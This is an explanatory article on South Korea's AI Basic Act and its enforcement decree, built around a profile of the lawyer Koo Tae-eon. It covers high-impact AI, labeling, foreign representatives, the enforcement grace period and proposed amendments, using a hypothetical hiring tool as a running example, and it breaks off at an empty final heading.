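# Koo Tae-eon on South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree

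## Who is Koo Tae-eon, and what is the AI Basic Act?

Koo Tae-eon (구태언) is a South Korean technology lawyer at the law firm Lin (법무법인 린) and a former prosecutor who specialised in computer crime. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is South Korea's framework law on artificial intelligence. It combines state support for the AI industry with duties for companies that supply certain kinds of AI. The Act leaves many details of those duties to an enforcement decree (시행령), a regulation that the government can change far more easily than the Act itself. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) drafts the decree and enforces the Act.

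### Koo's career and public record

Koo trained in the 24th class of the Judicial Research and Training Institute, where Korean lawyers of his generation trained. According to Asia Economy's *[Law Firm Now] Lin TMT Team*, a profile from 2023, he worked as a cybercrime specialist in the prosecution service's Computer Investigation Division, the forerunner of today's Advanced Crime Investigation Division. In 2006 he was at Kim & Chang, South Korea's largest law firm, handling information technology, intellectual property and digital forensics. He founded a boutique firm, Tech & Law (테크앤로), in 2012. It advised companies in fintech, digital healthcare, e-commerce and e-sports, including on "regulatory innovation", which in Korea usually means getting old rules changed or relaxed for new products.

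Lin is younger than Tech & Law. A group of mostly former Kim & Chang lawyers founded Lin in 2017, and the firm grew by taking over specialist practices. It absorbed Koo's firm in 2019, according to Choi (최, 2026), in *대륙아주·린, 'D&L' 시대 열어…10대 로펌 판도 바꾼다*. By the time of the 2023 profile, Koo was leading Lin's technology, media and telecommunications team, which had more than 30 legal experts, including former judges, prosecutors and in-house counsel. The team worked on large personal data breaches, internal controls at cryptocurrency exchanges, digital tokens for game companies and the rules on electric scooters. Koo said in the profile that its clients range "from large IT companies to small startups".

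Koo has also co-chaired the Legal Tech Industry Council, which the Korea Startup Forum, an association of startups, launched in December 2020 with 20 member companies. The members elected him alongside Lim Young-ik of the legal technology company Intellicon. Kim's *Korea Startup Forum Launches 'Legal Tech Industry Council'* gives Koo's title as chief executive of Tech & Law, more than a year after Lin had absorbed the law office of that name, so the name may have survived in a separate company. The council set up divisions for technology, public relations and "institutional improvement", the usual Korean term for reforming rules that an industry finds obstructive. In its founding declaration, it promised to help lawyers and their clients lead the digital transformation of legal services and to protect legal data. Kim quotes Lim and the Forum's chief executive, but not Koo.

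Koo's background is compatible with almost any view of the AI Basic Act, so it does not establish that he favours light regulation of AI. As co-chair of an industry council, he represents its members, and the dispute involving Korean legal technology companies is over who may offer legal services, which has little to do with the safety or labeling of AI. He also spent years prosecuting computer crime, and his team handles the aftermath of data breaches.

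As of December 2026, news searches for Koo's name turn up no column, interview or seminar talk in which he discusses the AI Basic Act or its decree, and no Lin publication on the subject signed by him. He may well have advised clients on it privately, or written about it somewhere news searches do not reach, such as the firm's website.

Lin's commercial interest in the Act is easier to document. In October 2026 Lin, the law firm Daeryuk Aju and the accounting firm Deloitte Anjin agreed to build a joint scheme to certify companies' AI compliance and help them manage it, according to Edaily's *대륙아주·린, 딜로이트 안진과 MOU… 'AI 컴플라이언스' 협력* (2026). Firms that sell such a service benefit when companies take the rules seriously. But some of Lin's startup clients would presumably prefer fewer rules, so even the firm's interest is mixed.

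Lin signed a merger contract with Daeryuk Aju on 9 November 2026. The two firms plan to register the merger from mid-December and launch publicly as D&L in January 2027. Choi calls it the largest merger of Korean law firms so far. Together they have 397 Korean lawyers, which would make the combined firm the sixth largest in the country. Daeryuk Aju brings litigation and regulatory defence, and Lin brings corporate advice, including a practice in AI, platforms and technology.

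### How the Act came about

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024 after merging 19 separate bills. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a briefing by another Korean law firm, attributes five of the bills to members of the party then in government, twelve to the opposition and two to members from both sides jointly. The President did not veto the bill within the 15 days allowed after receiving it. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 as Law No. 20676, and companies then had a year to prepare.

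English-language writers use several names for the law, including AI Framework Act and AI Act. Shin & Kim counted South Korea as the second jurisdiction with a general law on AI, after the European Union, while Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls the Act the world's first "fully implemented" horizontal regime, meaning one set of rules for all industries. Both descriptions can be true, because the EU legislated first but is phasing its rules in. Lee (이, 2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a column by a lawyer at the firm Yoon & Yang, notes that the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027. The EU's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

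South Korea chose a horizontal law, which covers all industries, whereas the United States and most other leading AI countries have regulated AI sector by sector or use by use. Park attributes South Korea's initial move towards the European model partly to the institutional incentives of the leading regulatory agency. Under a sectoral approach, the health authorities would deal with AI in hospitals and the financial authorities with AI in lending, but a horizontal law gives one ministry a role in every industry.

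Much of the Act deals with AI strategy and industrial promotion rather than regulation. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, describes South Korea as the first country to combine all three in a single law. The strategic part requires the science minister to draw up a master plan for AI with other ministries every three years. It also provides for a national committee on AI, a policy centre and an AI Safety Institute. A chapter on promotion covers support for research, technical standards and the adoption of AI by companies and public bodies. The chapter on ethics and trustworthiness comes after it and contains the duties that companies worry about.

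The Assembly voted to amend the Act on 30 December 2025 according to Shin & Kim, or 31 December according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The government promulgated the amendment as Law No. 21311 on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act came into force. The amendment turned the National AI Committee into a National AI Strategy Committee with more members and a wider mandate, added a definition of training data and created a legal basis for AI research institutes. The English text of the amended law attributed to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) uses the name "Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy" for the new committee.

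The amendment took effect in two steps. The changes to the committee and the support for AI specialists needed no further rules and applied from 22 January 2026. Other parts needed a revised decree, which MSIT released for comment on 21 May, and took effect with it on 21 July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) lists among these parts measures to encourage public-sector use of AI, including a procedure for confirming which AI products should receive priority in government purchasing. The amendments in force so far are therefore mostly about promotion and organisation.

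### The regulated categories and the companies

The Act's duties attach to three categories of AI, and each category has its own test.

High-impact AI is AI in certain listed fields that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights. The test looks at what a system does to people. Lee gives the examples of lending, insurance, hiring and medicine, where closer examination is necessary if AI makes a decision about a person or weighs heavily in one. An operator must check before launch whether its system falls into this category, and in case of doubt it can ask MSIT for an official confirmation. (This is a different procedure from the confirmation for government purchasing that arrived in July.)

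The Act defines generative AI by the kind of output it produces. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *South Korea Trends and Developments*, translate the definition as covering systems that produce text, sound, images, videos and other outputs based on the structure and characteristics of the input data. The main consequence is the labeling duty, which requires that users be told that a service runs on AI and that its output comes from AI.

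High-performance AI is AI that falls under the Act's safety duties because of the amount of computation used to train it, regardless of its purpose or output. The Act leaves the computation threshold to the enforcement decree.

The categories can overlap. A chatbot that helps a bank decide on loans could be both generative and high-impact, and if its underlying model took enough computation to train, that model would also be high-performance AI. Much ordinary software that uses AI, such as a program that forecasts demand in a warehouse, would probably belong to none of these categories.

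The duties fall on two kinds of "AI business operator". An AI development business operator develops AI and provides it to others. An AI user business operator offers products or services that incorporate AI from another company. "User" here means a business with customers of its own, not the person typing into a chatbot. Lee's standard example is an online shop that connects an outside company's language model to its customer service chat. The shop did not train the model, but it counts as an AI user business operator because it provides an AI service to the public.

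A company does not become an operator just because its employees use a chatbot to summarise internal documents. The risks of that use fall under other laws, on personal data, trade secrets and copyright. Whether the Act's duties apply to a company therefore depends on whether it provides AI or only uses it, and for Koo's range of clients this distinction probably matters more than company size. A large manufacturer that uses AI only internally may not be an operator, even though a five-person startup with a public chatbot is.

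### What an enforcement decree can and cannot change

Article 75 of the South Korean Constitution lets the President issue decrees on matters that a statute has delegated within a specifically defined scope, and on matters necessary to carry out a statute. Article 37 allows citizens' rights and freedoms to be restricted only by statute, so a decree cannot create a duty or penalty for companies that has no basis in the Act. The National Assembly also cannot leave the whole subject to a ministry, because under the Constitutional Court's case law a statute must contain enough for a reader to foresee the outline of the decree. If a decree goes beyond its statute, courts can refuse to apply it in the case before them.

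Within these limits, the government has fairly wide discretion. The responsible ministry drafts the decree and invites public comment, the cabinet deliberates on it, and the President promulgates it without a vote in the Assembly. This power is considerable for the AI Basic Act because the Act delegates many of the technical details of its obligations, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes.

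The July 2026 revision shows how delegation works. The amended Act defines "AI-vulnerable groups" as people who have difficulty using AI products and services. It guarantees them a say in policy but does not list them all. In its draft decree, MSIT proposed including women returning from career breaks, job seekers, farmers, fishers and employees of small companies outside the capital region, reasoning that they have less access to expensive, high-performance AI services. The ministry could extend the group because the Act had left its exact scope open, but it could not have used the decree to abolish the group's right to be heard.

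The regulated categories follow the same pattern. The government can raise or lower the computation threshold for high-performance AI by decree. The last item in the Act's list of high-impact fields lets the government add fields by decree, but nothing in the list lets it remove those the Assembly included. A decree also cannot suspend duties that the Act has already put into force. The current grace period is MSIT's decision to generally refrain from investigations and fines for at least a year, during which the duties still apply.

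Any change beyond this has to go through the Assembly, where several members have proposed amendments. Ahn (안, 2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Four of their lead sponsors, Kim Sung-won, Ahn Cheol-soo, Lee Hoon-ki and Kim Woo-young, had also sponsored bills that went into the original Act. Kim Sung-won's new bill would let the state designate and manage AI models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety, a new power that only a statute can create. Ahn Cheol-soo proposes to divide the labeling duty, so that developers mark output in a machine-readable form and the companies that build services on their models mark it in a form people can recognise. This also needs a statute, because it changes who owes which duty.

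Kim Woo-young's bill is harder to judge. It would exempt output from the labeling duty where AI has only helped with simple editing, such as colour correction or generating a background. The Act already allows the decree to make exceptions to that duty, so the government could arguably reach much the same result without the Assembly. But a later government would find it harder to withdraw an exemption written into the statute, which may be reason enough to put it there.

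The decree cannot resolve the more basic objections to the Act. *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), the Korean edition of Kim and Omaar's ITIF report, recommends a two-step remedy, starting with structural amendments by the National Assembly. It says that the Act, among other faults, defines AI too broadly. MSIT cannot narrow that definition by decree because it is in the Act itself.

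## Which systems and companies do the duties cover, and what is disputed?

Most of the argument over the Act's scope concerns high-impact AI, labeling and the division of duties between companies. The rule on domestic representatives has been less controversial. Koo has taken no public position on any of these issues, so the published objections come from trade associations, think tanks, academics and other lawyers.

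A hypothetical start-up in Seoul sells employers a hiring tool that runs on a language model from a large American company. The tool reads job applications, scores each applicant and writes a short summary for the recruiter. The applicant may never see the tool. The American company is an AI development business operator, and the start-up is an AI user business operator.

### High-impact AI

The Act names ten fields in which AI can count as high-impact, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Six are energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport, health services and medical devices. Three more are biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions by public bodies that affect the public, and the assessment of pupils up to secondary school. The last field covers judgments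 that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, for which the Act gives hiring and loan assessments as examples.

To qualify, a system must be in a listed field and its possible effect on people must be significant. A chatbot that gives out a hospital's opening hours is used in healthcare but is unlikely to have such an effect. The decree adds factors for MSIT to weigh, including the severity and frequency of the risk to basic rights and the particular features of the field.

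MSIT has interpreted the test narrowly. Its guidance gives great weight to whether a person steps in before the final decision. Officials said in January 2026 that about the only products that qualified at the time were self-driving vehicles of level 4 or above, which need no human driver in the conditions they are designed for. The hiring tool may fall outside the category under this interpretation, because a recruiter decides whom to hire.

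But suppose that 3,000 people apply and the recruiter opens only the 30 applications with the highest scores. The recruiter still chooses the new employee, but nobody has looked at the other 2,970 applicants. The scores therefore heavily influence the decision, which is enough for Lee to call for closer review, so the start-up would be unwise to rely on the recruiter's final say.

If the start-up asks MSIT to confirm the tool's status, the ministry should normally answer within 30 days and can extend that period once by another 30. If the tool is high-impact, the start-up must take several measures, which Moon, in *The Basic AI Act*, a guide for start-ups by a lawyer at Choi & Lee, sets out:

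- It must draw up and operate a risk management plan. For a hiring tool, this would presumably include checking whether the scores disadvantage women or older applicants.
- It must have a plan for explaining the tool's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data, as far as this is technically feasible.
- It must have a plan to protect users.
- It must have people manage and supervise the system.
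- It must prepare and keep documents that prove it has done all this. The decree sets the period at five years.

The national AI committee can add measures. Under the Act, operators should also try to assess a high-impact system's effect on basic rights before they offer it, but this duty is weaker than the others.

The explanation plan is the hardest part for this start-up, which did not train the model and may know little about the training data. Under the decree, a company that takes over a system counts as having carried out the measures if the developer has already done so and the company does not substantially change the system's functions. This helps a firm that resells a finished hiring tool, but it probably does little for a start-up that has turned a general-purpose model into one, since the model's developer had no reason to write a risk plan for hiring.

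Industry complained from the start that the category was vague. Five days after the Assembly passed the Act, the research arm of the Korea Internet Corporations Association published a paper calling it a promotion law that blocks industry, according to Asia Economy's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. Yoo's (2025) *South Korea's AI Law draws both support, concern from local startups* reports that Lee Se-young, head of the Generative AI Startup Association, welcomed the Act but wanted clearer guidance. Academic lawyers shared the concern, and in early 2025 the Korean AI Law Society set up a committee of 65 experts to study amendments, including to the Act's scope.

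The government's answer, given by a senior MSIT official in Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*, was that AI was developing so quickly that the ministry had decided to enact the law first and supplement it later through amendments or decrees. This argument has some merit, because a statute that tried to define a significant effect separately for reactors, loans and school marks would have taken far longer to write, and parts would soon have been out of date.

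But the later guidance took a lot of work to read. By January 2026, the subordinate rules and guidelines ran to 420 pages. Asia Economy's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* describes a policy manager at a start-up who could do almost no other work while going through them, and who considered the company lucky to have someone to do it. The article also reports fears that start-ups would assume their products were high-impact and develop them too cautiously. If MSIT's narrow reading holds, much of that caution would be unnecessary.

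This reading may not hold, however, because the emphasis on a human decision comes from the ministry, and nothing in the statutory definition exempts a system because a person signs off on its output. A future minister could interpret the definition more broadly without any change to the Act. Park criticises this way of making a law flexible. He would keep the legal duties and the list of covered companies precise, and adapt the rules to new technology through international industry standards.

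Kim and Omaar object to the kind of duty as well as its scope. They class high-impact designation, transparency labels and computation thresholds as process-based reporting that adds paperwork without making companies substantively accountable. The hiring tool example gives their objection some support. The start-up could write every plan, keep every document for five years and still sell a tool that scores older applicants unfairly, because the Act sets no limit on error or bias. The best reply is that the documents are useful afterwards, because a rejected applicant cannot test a scoring model from outside and an investigator would struggle to do so without records.

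Industry wants a narrower category, but a bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other members would widen it to include AI that significantly influences decisions on job placement, the allocation of work and personnel management. According to the journalist Ahn, the sponsors argue that employers now use AI well beyond hiring, and that this could lead to excessive control of workers and threaten their job security. The bill also covers people who work without being employees, including many delivery riders.

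If an employer began using the same scores to assign shifts or choose people for promotion, that would matter to the start-up. The present wording may already cover some of these uses, since hiring is only an example of a judgment that affects a person's rights. The government could also add workplace management by decree. The bill would remove the doubt, but it would also cover many fairly ordinary scheduling programs if "significant" remains as loose as it is now.

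### Labeling

The labeling duty covers more than generative AI. Companies must also tell users in advance that a high-impact product runs on AI. The strictest rule applies to deepfakes, which the Act describes as artificial sound, images or video that is hard to tell from reality. Users must be able to recognise clearly that AI made a deepfake.

Companies have some choice in how they do this. Lee mentions terms of use, manuals and on-screen messages as ways of giving notice. The rules for output depend on whether it stays inside the service or leaves it. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* explains that when a user downloads or shares a text, image or video, the company can either apply a mark that people can see or hear, or tell the user in text or speech that the output comes from AI and put a machine-readable mark, such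 as metadata, in the file.

Machine-readable marks alone are therefore not enough for ordinary exported output, but an invisible digital watermark is enough for works such as animated webtoons if they are not deepfakes. For deepfakes, the company must use a clearly recognisable label and consider users' age, among other things, so a label that adults understand may not be enough in an app for children.

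The main exceptions to the notice and marking duties are where the use of AI is already obvious and where the operator uses the AI only for its own internal work.

For the hiring tool, the start-up would notify the employer in the contract or on the login page, unless the product's name already makes the use of AI obvious. The summaries need a mark because they are generated text. Inside the tool, a line above each summary would probably be enough. If the recruiter exports the summaries as a PDF, the start-up must either print a visible label in the file or both show a message at download and add metadata. The visible label is safer, since metadata disappears when someone copies the text into an email.

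The deepfake rule would not apply, because the tool produces only text. It could apply if the start-up added a realistic video interviewer. The exception for internal work does not cover the start-up, because the start-up supplies the tool to other companies. An employer that built the same tool for its own recruiters could probably rely on the exception.

Two of the bills from July 2026 would change these rules. One, which Kim Woo-young and 16 other members proposed on 8 July, would exempt simple editing from labelling. This makes sense for colour correction, which photo software has done automatically for years, because people will stop noticing AI labels if almost every picture carries one. But the bill would also exempt generating a background, which is riskier. A genuine photograph of a politician in front of a generated crime scene could mislead people more than a wholly artificial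 portrait. An exemption based on how much of an image AI has changed would not account for this, so the deepfake rule would still have to apply to edited pictures. The start-up would gain nothing from the bill, because writing a summary is more than simple editing.

Ahn Cheol-soo's bill of 26 July would make the American developer responsible for the machine-readable mark and the start-up responsible for the visible label. At present the Act's broad wording covers both companies, since the developer provides generative AI and the start-up provides a product that uses it. MSIT's guidelines, however, place the duty on the company that supplies the service directly to the user, here the start-up. The bill's division is technically sensible because the developer controls how the model generates text and the start-up controls what appears on the screen. But the developer's watermark may not survive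 if the start-up's software rewrites or shortens the text.

### The domestic representative

The Act applies to conduct abroad if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea, but MSIT cannot easily inspect or question a company with no presence there. Article 36 therefore requires certain foreign operators without an address or place of business in Korea to appoint a local representative and report the appointment to the ministry.

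The decree sets three thresholds, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, or roughly 700 million US dollars
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

The first threshold is based on a company's worldwide revenue from all its businesses. A very large foreign company with a small AI service in Korea could therefore need a representative, while a foreign start-up with 900,000 Korean users a day and little revenue would not.

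The representative has only three tasks. It submits the results of the safety measures that developers of high-performance AI must take once training uses at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It applies to MSIT when the foreign company wants to know whether its system is high-impact. It also helps the company carry out the measures for high-impact AI, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while performing these tasks, the foreign company is responsible as though it had broken the law itself.

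In the hiring example, the American developer would easily exceed the revenue threshold and would need a representative if it had no place of business in Korea. The start-up would not need one because it is Korean. The developer's representative would not help the start-up much, because the representative deals with the authorities. If the start-up needed an outline of the training data for its explanation plan, it would still depend on its contract with the developer. A rejected applicant could not take complaints to the representative either.

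CCIA (2025), comments on the draft decree by a trade association of large technology companies, does not include this duty in its opening list of serious concerns, although some of the association's members are the kind of company that would have to comply. Complying is cheap for a company of that size. A more serious criticism is that the duty may achieve little. South Korea's data protection law has a similar rule, and members of the Assembly complained for years that foreign platforms met it by appointing small agencies with little authority. In 2025 the Assembly tightened that rule, so that a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary must generally appoint the subsidiary. The AI Basic Act has no such requirement.

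### Developers, deployers and users

The duties are hardest to apply where several companies stand between the model and the person it affects. In August 2025, Digitimes quoted an unnamed lawyer who asked who is responsible for giving prior notice. There is no reason to assume the lawyer was Koo.

CCIA makes the same complaint about the Act as a whole. It considers the term "AI business operator" too broad and says that the Act and the draft decree use it inconsistently. It asked MSIT to separate the duties of developers, who build and supply systems, from those of deployers, who integrate them into services for end users. It also wanted "user" to mean only the end user, not a company that builds the AI into its own service.

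This would suit CCIA's members, many of whom sell models to other businesses. The American developer owes the start-up notice and protection if the start-up counts as its user, but more of the work falls to the start-up if only the employer does. The members' interest doesn't make the argument wrong, since a company that builds products on language models hardly needs a notice telling it that they are AI.

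Park, who has less to gain from it, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that MSIT used the decree and guidelines to change whom the Act protects. In his view, the Act originally required developers and deployers to protect "affected persons", meaning people whose lives, safety or basic rights an AI system significantly affects, but now mainly protects users, including businesses that deploy AI, from their suppliers. Park grants that this narrowed the Act's reach, but it also made developers responsible for protecting sophisticated business customers, who often have more control over how a system operates than the developer does.

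In the hiring example, the employer chooses the tool, decides how much weight to give its scores and rejects applicants because of them. But the employer provides no AI to anyone, so it is probably a user rather than an operator and would owe none of the duties described above. The applicant receives no service from the start-up, so he or she is only an affected person. The start-up must therefore protect its user, the employer, who is the party least likely to suffer from a bad score. Korean civic groups raised this objection to the draft decree, citing hospitals, lenders and recruiting companies as examples.

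CCIA's definition of a user would not help here. The end user who receives the hiring tool is still the employer.

One of the Act's basic principles is that affected persons, including job applicants, should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. But breaching this principle carries no fine. South Korea's data protection law goes further. It gives people the right to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, or to demand an explanation of it, and this binds the employer. Defenders of the narrow reading can fairly say that the AI Basic Act need not repeat this right. But the right covers only fully automated decisions, so if a recruiter glances at the ranking and clicks to confirm it, the employer can argue that neither law applies.

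Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, an employer that uses a high-risk hiring system is a deployer with duties of its own. Once the postponed rules apply, these will include telling applicants that it is using the system. South Korea would have to amend its statute to do the same. According to Park, the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy has already called, in its National AI Action Plan, for amendments to correct the structural flaws of the AI Basic Act. Of the mid-2026 bills, Ahn Cheol-soo's comes closest to separating the roles, but only for labeling, and it would give the employer no duty towards the applicant.

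## How is the Act enforced, and should enforcement have waited?

Enforcement normally starts with a fact-finding investigation. Under Article 40, MSIT can open one when it suspects a breach or when someone files a report or complaint. It can demand documents and send officials to inspect records at the company's premises. MSIT can order the company to correct any breach it finds. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), MSIT can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. The highest administrative fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 US dollars.

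MSIT can fine a company for failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, or disobeying a corrective order. Other breaches, such as unlabeled output or a missing risk management plan, lead only to a corrective order, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). Cooley also lists refusing an inspection as grounds for a fine, but Shin & Kim does not.

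Suppose the start-up with the hiring tool lets recruiters export its summaries without any mark, and a competitor complains. MSIT could investigate and order the start-up to add the mark. If the start-up obeyed, it would pay no fine. But if it had never told employers that the tool runs on AI, MSIT could fine it without ordering a correction first. This is slightly odd, because MSIT can immediately fine a company for breaching a duty it could meet with one line in a contract, but not for breaching the much heavier duties for high-impact AI.

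Many companies feared an investigation more than a fine. Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, asked the National Assembly in February 2025 to ensure that investigations would not infringe operators' rights. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, which covers the hearing, describes a fear that competitors could trigger an inspection with a false report. At a meeting with MSIT that April, a start-up representative said that answering one malicious complaint could destroy a company without a legal team. The worry is reasonable for a very small firm, since most of the burden comes before anyone has established a breach.

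The ministry offered to write exceptions into the decree. Participants at the meeting replied that exceptions without clear criteria would give officials too much discretion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. Under the draft decree of November 2025, MSIT could decline to investigate if it already had enough evidence or if the complaint had an improper purpose. The second ground only partly meets the start-ups' concern, because officials would first have to determine why someone complained, and a competitor acting in bad faith can still be right that a label is missing.

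### What the grace period suspends

MSIT is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year from 22 January 2026. Shin & Kim say the deferral also covers corrective orders. The ministry says it will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Digital Today also lists damage to the nation as an example.

These examples leave a lot to judgement. If a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, MSIT could clearly investigate. A hiring tool that marked down older applicants is a harder case, because discrimination violates a basic right but seems much less serious than the ministry's other example.

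The duties still bind companies during this period because the Act is in force and a ministry's announcement cannot amend it. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that MSIT also turned down requests to suspend the duties themselves. South Korea's general statute on administrative fines lets an authority impose a fine up to five years after a breach ends, so MSIT could in principle fine a company in 2027 for a notice that was missing in 2026. The company would probably argue that it had relied on the ministry's announcement, but this would be a poor defence if the notice was still missing after the grace period.

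Companies can meanwhile take questions to a help desk run by the Korea Software Industry Association, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Some start-ups told Asia Economy that they were reluctant to give the government internal information and technical material. The desk keeps consultations confidential and accepts anonymous questions, which should help with general questions but less with questions that depend on how a product works.

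MSIT has set a minimum length for the grace period but no end date, so the earliest it could end is 22 January 2027. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a July 2026 paper by Seungmin Helen Lee for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, still treated an extension as an open question. Neither that paper nor the journalist Ahn's August overview of the amendment bills mentions an extension or an investigation under the exceptions. MSIT may have decided on an extension since then, and it could be looking into a complaint without having announced it.

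### From the September draft to the final decree

MSIT had planned to finish the decree by the end of June 2025 but only presented a first draft, with 34 provisions, to the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September. Nine days later it released drafts of the accompanying notices and guidelines and began an informal survey of opinion. The formal comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December.

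Two days after public comment closed, the ministry named the five subjects that had drawn the most responses. MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) lists them as the definition of AI businesses and their differing duties, transparency, safety, the procedure for confirming whether AI is high-impact, and the duties of companies that supply high-impact AI. The ministry said it would make only minor amendments. The President signed the decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026), and it took effect with the Act the next day.

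The largest concession was on the grace period, which is enforcement policy and needed no change to the decree. In September, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) raised the idea without fixing a length. Its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that by November the ministry had promised at least a year without fines. In January it extended the grace period to cover investigations as well. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had told the Assembly on 29 October that he was considering this because AI start-ups felt heavy pressure over investigations.

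The final decree greatly narrows one of the four grounds for requiring a foreign company to appoint a domestic representative. Three are thresholds based on revenue and users. Under the November draft, the fourth would have covered a company that MSIT had asked for data after an incident involving its AI service. It now covers only a company that MSIT has already fined for disobeying an order, so it can hardly apply during the grace period, when the ministry generally issues no orders or fines.

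The final decree also adds two conditions to the computation threshold for high-performance AI. The system must use cutting-edge technology, and its risks must be able to affect basic rights broadly and significantly. The ministry's November summary mentions further risk factors only in general terms, so the final decree may just state them more explicitly.

### Postpone, suspend, amend or clarify?

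Koo has not publicly backed any remedy for the Act's supposed faults. Others have proposed four remedies, which would leave companies in quite different legal positions.

| Remedy | Who can adopt it | Do the present duties apply? | Can MSIT impose sanctions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the Act's regulatory parts | National Assembly | No, until the new date | No |
| Suspend investigations and fines | MSIT, or the Assembly by statute | Yes | Generally not, apart from any exceptions |
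| Amend the duties or sanctions | National Assembly | Yes, until the amendment takes effect | Yes, under the rules then in force |
| Clarify the decree or guidelines | The government for the decree, MSIT for guidelines | Yes, with clearer limits | Yes |

At the February 2025 hearing, Park Seong-ho proposed that the promotional parts of the Act take effect first and that the regulatory parts follow in phases after two or three years. He argued that South Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, and that starting with regulation could burden the whole industry. According to Seungmin Lee, at least one member of the Assembly proposed a delay until January 2029.

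Hwang Jeong-a, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly, wanted to suspend the sanctions instead. At the October 2025 audit, she asked for about three years without investigations or fines for start-ups and other young technology companies. Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon* reports that she also wanted companies to have time to correct a breach before being fined. The Act already requires MSIT to order a correction first in cases involving unlabeled output or high-impact AI, so this proposal would have made a difference for missing notices and missing representatives.

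The Korean AI Law Society concentrated on amending the statute. According to an Asia Economy report, its amendment committee worked in five subcommittees, whose subjects included investigations and sanctions. The report does not name Koo as a member. The society later sent its proposals to the Assembly. Its president, Choi Kyung-jin of Gachon University, said ten days before the Act took effect that "what is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation". But *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Financial News, 2026) reports that Choi wanted the debate on amendments to begin alongside enforcement, so criticizing the Act's wording did not necessarily mean supporting a delay.

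The government has since shown some preference for amendment over new laws. In November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee adopted guidelines telling ministries to consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before they draft new ones. According to Park Jong-jin (박, 2026) in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, the committee did this because Assembly members had introduced 477 bills that mention AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four-year term.

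Clarifying the decree is the most modest remedy, and it is what CCIA and the start-ups at the April meeting asked for. A company could then tell whether a duty applies to it, but would have no extra time to comply.

MSIT chose to suspend sanctions, for a shorter period than Hwang wanted but for companies of every size. *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time* (Yoo, 2025) reports that MSIT had told the new president's planning team in June 2025 that suspending fines would have a similar effect to delaying the provision on fines. That is nearly true of the fines themselves, but the Act's duties remain in force during a suspension, so a bank that buys the hiring tool can insist in its contract that the start-up comply with them. The start-up also gets less certainty than it would from a postponement, because MSIT can end the grace period without a vote in the Assembly once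 the promised year is over.

### Were companies ready?

The most widely quoted evidence for delaying enforcement is a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports start-ups. It covered 101 South Korean AI companies, according to DigiconAsia. Only two companies (2%) were preparing a response plan. Another 49 (48.5%) did not know the details of the Act and were unprepared, and 49 (48.5%) knew about it but were not responding adequately.

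Asia Economy's report does not explain how Startup Alliance chose the companies or worded the questions, so the figures may not represent all Korean AI start-ups. Even if the sample was random, a result of two companies out of 101 is compatible with a true share of up to about 7%. But unless the sample was badly skewed, very few start-ups were ready a month before the Act took effect.

The survey provides less evidence on whether a delay would have helped. Almost a year after promulgation, nearly half of the companies still did not know the details. A short guide or a telephone call might have helped them much more than extra time alone. The published figures also do not show how many of the 101 companies had heavy duties under the Act. A company that only needed to add a notice and a label could have been unprepared in December and still complied by February.

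The case for waiting is stronger for companies that knew about the Act but had not responded adequately. Their main concerns included the definition of generative AI, the scope of the notice duty and the criteria for high-impact AI. MSIT published its final transparency guideline only on 21 January 2026, the day before the duties began. A small company would have been unwise to redesign its product around a draft that might change. This justifies some months of leniency after the final rules appeared, and arguably the full year that MSIT gave, but not three years unless the guidelines are still unclear after companies have had time to use them.

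### The case against waiting

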